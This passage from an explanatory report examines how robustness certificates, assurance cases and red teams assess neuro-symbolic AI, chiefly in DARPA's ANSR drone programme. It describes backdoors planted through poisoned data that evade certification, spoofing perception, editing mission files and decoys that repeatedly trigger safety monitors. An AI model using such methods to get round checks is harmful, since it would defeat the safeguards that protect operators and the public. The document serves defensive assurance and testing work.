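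An attacker may also make changes outside the bound. On a small colour image, a ten-by-ten-pixel sticker that alters each colour value by 0.5 makes a change of length 8.7, while the road-sign certificates of Yang and colleagues cover changes of length up to 1. Certificates of this kind do not cover moved objects, edited rules or a different value of the known number c. A designer could include some of these, for example by giving c a range, but would have to anticipate them.

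A proof about a network may not hold on the computer that runs it, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that a verifier that assumes one order may therefore give guarantees that fail for a deployed network. An exported copy of a network might also differ from the original. *TorchLean* avoids the need for a copy by defining the network once in Lean and using that definition both to run it and to verify it.

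Poisoned training data can leave a backdoor that these certificates miss. The verifier analyses the finished network on particular images, usually clean ones. A white three-by-three-pixel patch on a black background changes each pixel it covers by 1, a thousand times the limit in the digit tests by Manginas and colleagues. The verifier could therefore certify a network with a backdoor on every clean digit. It could even certify the wrong answer on an image with the patch, since a well-planted backdoor may also resist small changes. A guarantee against poisoning would need to bound something else, such as the number of training examples an attacker could alter.

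## What red teams do in assurance programmes

Certificates, test results and attacks each cover different conditions, so anyone deciding whether a system is safe to use needs to combine them. Developers often do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated safety or performance claims. In an assurance programme, a red team looks for flaws in that argument as well as in the system.

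### A small assurance case

Suppose a company wants to show that its drone never enters a keep-out zone, such as the airspace over a hospital.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The drone never enters a keep-out zone. |
| Argument | Every planned route stays at least 10 metres outside the zones, and the drone never strays more than 6 metres from its route. |
| Evidence for the first step | A proof about the route planner |
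| Evidence for the second step | Position records from 500 test flights |

If both steps are true, the claim follows, because 6 is less than 10. But a false satellite signal could shift the drone's calculated position by 50 metres, and the drone would fly into a zone while its records showed it on course. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter form of assurance case, calls such a doubt a defeater. It asks developers to search for defeaters and record them, to counter the tendency to look only for supporting evidence.

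*Assurance 2.0* also requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. Nobody sent false signals during the 500 flights, so a vulnerable drone would have passed them as easily as a resistant one, and they provide no evidence about this defeater. If a red team sends a strong false signal, a resistant drone might pass the test 95 per cent of the time and a vulnerable one 10 per cent. If the drone seemed equally likely to be resistant or vulnerable beforehand, a pass would then raise the probability that it is resistant to 0.90. With a weak signal that a vulnerable drone would survive 90 per cent of the time, a pass would raise it only to 0.51. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance unless the team can show that it would probably have worked on a vulnerable system.

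*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a larger case for ArduCopter, an autonomous surveillance drone. The case has to establish intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, intent means that the specification describes what people need, correctness means that the system meets the specification, and innocuity means that anything else the system does is harmless. If someone left the hospital off the list of keep-out zones, the drone could be correct and still fail on intent.

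### Attacking a claim and collecting failures

Some red teams look for any failure they can find. They might discover that snow hides the colour of a car, or that a long message crashes the drone's radio. Other teams attack a specific claim. They start from its wording and look for a case that meets all its conditions but makes the claim false. The developers would still care about the snow problem, but it is not evidence against the claim about keep-out zones.

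Collecting failures suits early development, when the claims about the system are still vague. Later, the person approving the system cannot tell from a list of 200 failures whether any claim is false. Attacking the claims directly can miss dangers that nobody wrote a claim about. For example, a drone could avoid every keep-out zone and still hit a crane. The red team should therefore also be able to report that a claim is missing.

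*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares published work by AI red teams and cybersecurity red teams. The AI teams all exploited an AI component, but did not report the scanning and vulnerability analysis that are routine in cybersecurity. The paper recommends treating AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming and testing the non-AI components too. In a neuro-symbolic system, those components often hold the rules. A team that attacked only the drone's camera would not test who can edit the file listing the keep-out zones.

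### DARPA's plan

The most detailed public plan for red-teaming neuro-symbolic systems is in DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, the June 2022 announcement inviting teams to join the programme. DARPA hypothesises that several weaknesses of machine learning arise because networks cannot use context and background knowledge, and because they treat each set of data as unrelated to the others. It expects systems that learn symbolic knowledge and reason with it to be more robust, cope better with new situations and provide evidence for assurance.

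One of these expectations could be met without the other. A system might be easier to analyse because its rules are readable, yet be just as easy to fool. The announcement defines a trustworthy system as one that withstands ordinary and adversarial changes, has an assurance framework that supports judgements about safety and risk, and behaves predictably with respect to a specification.

The test case is a reconnaissance mission over a crowded city. A soldier chooses the area, and an autonomous aircraft has to explore it without further help and avoid collisions. It also has to build a "common operating picture", a shared account of who and what is where. The aircraft would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can include weapons, and a human would supervise its use.

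DARPA divided the work into four technical areas:

| Area | Task |
|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms and architectures | Build systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning |
| 2. Specification and assurance | Analyse those systems, gather evidence and estimate the remaining risk |
| 3. Platforms and demonstration | Provide the aircraft, simulator, data and mission problems |
| 4. Assurance assays and evaluation | Build a test harness that includes adversarial AI, and act as a red team |

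The first phase, planned to last 18 months, tests parts of the mission separately. In one test, the aircraft chooses safe manoeuvres while perception is assumed to be perfect. In another, it recognises activities while a person guides the flight. A third test, of building the operating picture, assumes both perfect perception and human guidance. The second phase combines the parts over 15 months, and the third consists of another 15 months of live exercises at defence department facilities.

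This order makes early faults easier to locate, but the first phase cannot show how perception errors affect planning. If an attacker makes the network mistake a wall for open sky, a planner given the wall's true position will still avoid it. Only tests of the joined system can show whether the rules stop such an error or pass it on.

### What the red team has to do

The fourth team must attack the assurance claims and the assurance case, devise adversarial methods for the new hybrid algorithms, and find ways to spoof the machine learning. It also develops benchmarks, refines the programme's metrics and chooses the baselines. The announcement does not specify whether the team may also poison training data or tamper with stored rules.

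DARPA specifies "semantic variations" for the adversarial evaluation, such as changes to the types of things in a scene and how they move. The target is a performance loss of less than 5 per cent compared with the training scenarios. Anyone reporting a result needs to state whether the loss is a percentage of the original performance or a difference in percentage points.

The choice of scenes matters much more. FiLM, one of the models that Mouselinos and colleagues attacked, would easily meet a 5 per cent target on randomly rearranged scenes but miss it by a wide margin when a trained adversary chose the scenes for ten questions at a time.

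An average can also hide a serious weakness. If an aircraft fails completely whenever a white van appears, and white vans appear in 4 per cent of the test scenes, its average loss is about 4 per cent. An opponent who discovered this would bring a white van every time. The red team should therefore report the average alongside the worst kind of scene it found and how easily an opponent could arrange that scene.

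Earlier research produced monitors that switch an autonomous vehicle to a safe fallback when its learned parts behave unexpectedly. DARPA's announcement notes that frequent fallbacks keep the vehicle safe but can stop it from completing its mission. An attacker could therefore defeat the system by placing decoys that repeatedly trigger the monitor. Every safety claim would still hold, so the assurance case also needs a claim about the mission.

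### Attacks inside an assured region

Teams in the second area have to map a system's "assured regions", where the evidence supports the claim that the system meets its specification, and its "regions of no-assurance", where the evidence does not support that claim. Suppose developers claim that an aircraft never hits a building when the wind is at most 8 metres per second and visibility is at least 500 metres. The mission may involve winds of up to 15 metres per second, and the red team causes three collisions, all in good visibility.

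| Wind at the collision | Region | Effect on the assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | Assured | Refutes the claim |
| 12 m/s | Expected in the mission but not assured | Leaves the claim intact and raises the estimated risk |
| 25 m/s | Outside the expected mission | Matters only if the aircraft might be used there after all |

A single collision inside the region refutes the claim that collisions never happen there. It would not refute a claim that at most 1 per cent of flights end in a collision. Five collisions in 100 randomly chosen flights would be strong evidence against that second claim, since a system with a true rate of 1 per cent would have five or more only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If a red team found five collisions by searching through thousands of scenes, they would be little evidence about the average rate, but they would show that an attacker can cause collisions.

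The red team can also vary something that the region's definition doesn't mention. For example, in calm, clear weather, it might park a lorry with a picture of an empty street on its side. If the aircraft flies into something as a result, the developers might reply that they never meant to cover painted lorries, but they would then be admitting that the region is smaller than they had claimed.

Developers could protect any claim by excluding each failure as it appeared. DARPA partly guards against this by asking for an assured region as large as possible relative to the expected mission. A useful report would give the size of the region before and after the red team's work, because a claim that holds only after the developers halved the region is much weaker than one that holds over the original region.

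### What has been published since 2022

*ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (DARPA, September 2023) named the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to test the other teams' work. Eight organisations, including Monash University and the University of California, Los Angeles, would develop algorithms. Four of them (SRI International, Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace) would also work on assurance.

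The most informative later paper, *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024), describes the simulator and more than 9,000 variations of search missions prepared for the first evaluation. The missions varied in the aircraft's height and route, the weather and the camera noise. The simulator was designed to work with the government evaluation team's test harness and red-teaming, but the paper doesn't describe the attacks. Live field tests were still to come.

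Keno and colleagues give each mission a file of symbolic information, which can contain keep-out zones, the probability that a target is in each part of the search area, and descriptions such as "the car has a white garage on its right". This file may be the only way to tell two identical cars apart. It provides trustworthy context as long as an attacker cannot change it. An attacker who could edit the file would not need to fool the camera, because moving a high probability to the wrong part of the city might be enough to send the aircraft there.

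*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) reports how the Monash team's system performed on this simulator. The aircraft had five minutes to find cars in an area 500 metres square, and a report counted as correct if it was within 5 metres of the right car. Some scenes contained decoys of the right type and colour outside the search area. The table shows the average success rate for different combinations of parts.

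| Planning | Perception | Symbolic world model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | No | 29.58 |
| Monash | Baseline | No | 31.67 |
| Baseline | Monash | No | 36.17 |
| Baseline | Monash | Yes | 36.32 |
| Monash | Monash | No | 40.27 |
| Monash | Monash | Yes | 61.82 |

The world model combines sightings over time and rejects impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. It added 21.6 points with Monash's planner and almost nothing with the baseline planner, so its benefit depended on the planner. The full system also had better neural networks than the baseline, so its advantage does not measure the effect of explicit reasoning alone.

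The developers produced these results themselves, and an average over varied missions does not show how much an attack would lower that average. Cai and colleagues also gave the world model a correct map of walls, trees and roads at the start. A red team could test what happens when that map is wrong. If the map falsely showed a wall where a car was standing, the world model might reject a correct sighting of the car.

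Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, using US defence department estimates from June 2025, puts the programme's budget at $9.6 million in the 2023 financial year, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, about $46.6 million in total. The article attributes the 2026 drop to a budget reorganisation and, probably, to the programme nearing completion. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* puts the institute's share at $5.4 million, for a framework that combines large pretrained models with logic programming.

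The announcement gave January 2023 as the start date bidders should assume, so the third phase would end in January 2027. By December 2026, neither DARPA nor the laboratory appeared to have published phase results, a report on a live exercise, red-team findings or the laboratory's attack methods. The programme's public page, DARPA's *ANSR*, repeats the hypothesis and the definition of trustworthiness but gives no results.

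Outsiders therefore can't judge whether any system met the 5 per cent target, or whether the laboratory disproved a claim inside an assured region. They also don't know whether it compared the systems with neural networks trained on the same data, which it would need to do to attribute any improvement to the explicit reasoning. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a description of one team's project, acknowledges that the expected advantages of neuro-symbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples", which the programme was supposed to provide.

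DARPA has good reason to keep some findings secret, since a detailed account of an attack on a military aircraft could help an opponent. But without describing any attack, it could publish how many claims the red team tested and refuted, the average and worst losses, and how much the testers knew.

### What other schemes ask of adversarial testing

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives red teams a common vocabulary for describing attacks. It is not an approval process, so it sets no pass mark and doesn't require an independent tester. A team could use it to check that it hasn't overlooked poisoning or attacks on availability, but would still have to decide which claims to test and how much effort to put into each test.

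The taxonomy covers predictive and generative AI but has no separate category for systems that reason with explicit rules. Altering an image fits easily under evasion attacks, but editing one of a program's rules after training is harder to classify and may look like an ordinary cybersecurity problem. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations of Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Renkhoff and Song, 2024) identified a similar gap in testing methods and called for frameworks made for neuro-symbolic AI.

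Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), puts more weight on formal guarantees. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the programme's teams as experts in formal verification, category theory (a branch of mathematics) and "sociotechnical integration". That summary doesn't mention adversarial testing, though the programme may include some.

For a system that acts in the world, a guarantee of this kind needs an explicit specification and usually a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. The guarantee depends on these, so a red team would look for real situations that the model leaves out and harmful behaviour that the specification allows.

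DARPA's newer programme, CLARA, addresses explicit reasoning more directly. It aims to build high-assurance systems by combining machine learning with automated reasoning (DARPA, 2026). DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability to humans, achieved through automated proofs and vetted pieces of logic. This definition leaves out resistance to adversarial changes, which the earlier programme included in its definition of trustworthiness. However, CLARA's separate verification and validation teams could test whether the vetted logic still gives safe results when a network supplies it with false concepts.

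### How independent should the testers be?

The main argument for independent red teams is that developers tend to test what they have already thought of, as did the designers of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Developers may also lose funding or a contract if their system fails. DARPA let bidders combine the first two technical areas in one proposal but no others, so nobody could propose to build a system and red-team it in the same bid.

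People who work on both a system's algorithms and its assurance can choose better evidence because they know how the system works, but they can also bring the same mistaken assumption to both. An engineer who overlooks painted lorries when designing the network will probably overlook them when defining the assured region. Four organisations work in both areas, which makes the laboratory's separate role more important.

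A separate tester can still lack independence from the project. Under the announcement, all teams are expected to collaborate, and a red team that helps fix a weakness must later judge a repair it helped design. A second group could check those repairs. Setting the metrics and baselines before the final tests would also help, since the laboratory has input into all of them and could otherwise face pressure to adjust them after seeing the results.

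### Should the testers know the rules?

Testers justify having full access to the rules, the network and the assurance case on the grounds that they have weeks to find a weakness while an opponent may have years, and that rules can leak. Developers may object that a real opponent would not have this access, so the test exaggerates the danger. But the team can also use the rules to work out which false concepts lead to the output it wants. Without them, a failed attack may only mean that the team guessed badly.

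The US military tests cybersecurity in two stages, a cooperative search for vulnerabilities followed by an adversarial assessment. In a March 2025 presentation on AI security, DARPA (2025) stated that the defence department had no equivalent red-teaming phases for AI, and proposed a similar sequence. For a neuro-symbolic system, the first stage could give the testers full access, including permission to run the symbolic program with concepts they choose. The second would limit them to the access a realistic opponent could get. If an attack works in the first stage but fails in the second, safety depends on keeping something secret, and the assurance case should list that as an assumption.

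For each test, the red team should state whether the attacker can read the system's rules and whether the attacker can change them. A system that withstands an attacker who has read its mission file may fail at once against one who can edit it.

### When may testing stop?

Developers can set the number of tests for ordinary random variation in advance. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 random scenes, they need it to pass about 3,000 such tests without a failure. These tests don't measure how often the system fails in scenes that an attacker chooses.

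Another way to assess an assurance case is to count the doubts about its argument, called defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes Baconian probability, written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number that developers have resolved. If a red team finds two more defeaters in a case at 8|10, the score drops to 8|12, although the system is no worse and people understand it better. A carelessly prepared case with two trivial defeaters, both resolved, would score a perfect 2|2. The measure is useful for tracking unresolved doubts, but developers who use it as a target have a reason not to look for more.

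Assurance 2.0, as the same paper explains, requires someone to accept any unresolved defeaters before the case is complete. This acceptance is a more transparent reason to stop than the absence of new failures, because it identifies the risk and the person who took it. The record should also state how much effort the red team spent, which threat models it tried and what access it had. The person accepting the risk needs to know if the team stopped because it ran out of money.

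Such a decision can't be permanent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Johnson and Li, 2026) proposes connecting evidence from testing, verification and monitoring throughout a system's life, and lists combining that evidence and certifying systems over their lifetime among the unsolved problems. A developer might reasonably keep old results after correcting a spelling mistake in the operator's manual. But a change to the rules should reopen the claims that depend on them, because a new rule can make a harmless confusion between two concepts dangerous even if the network stays the same. A new attack that would have broken the system during the original tests should also reopen the claims it affects.
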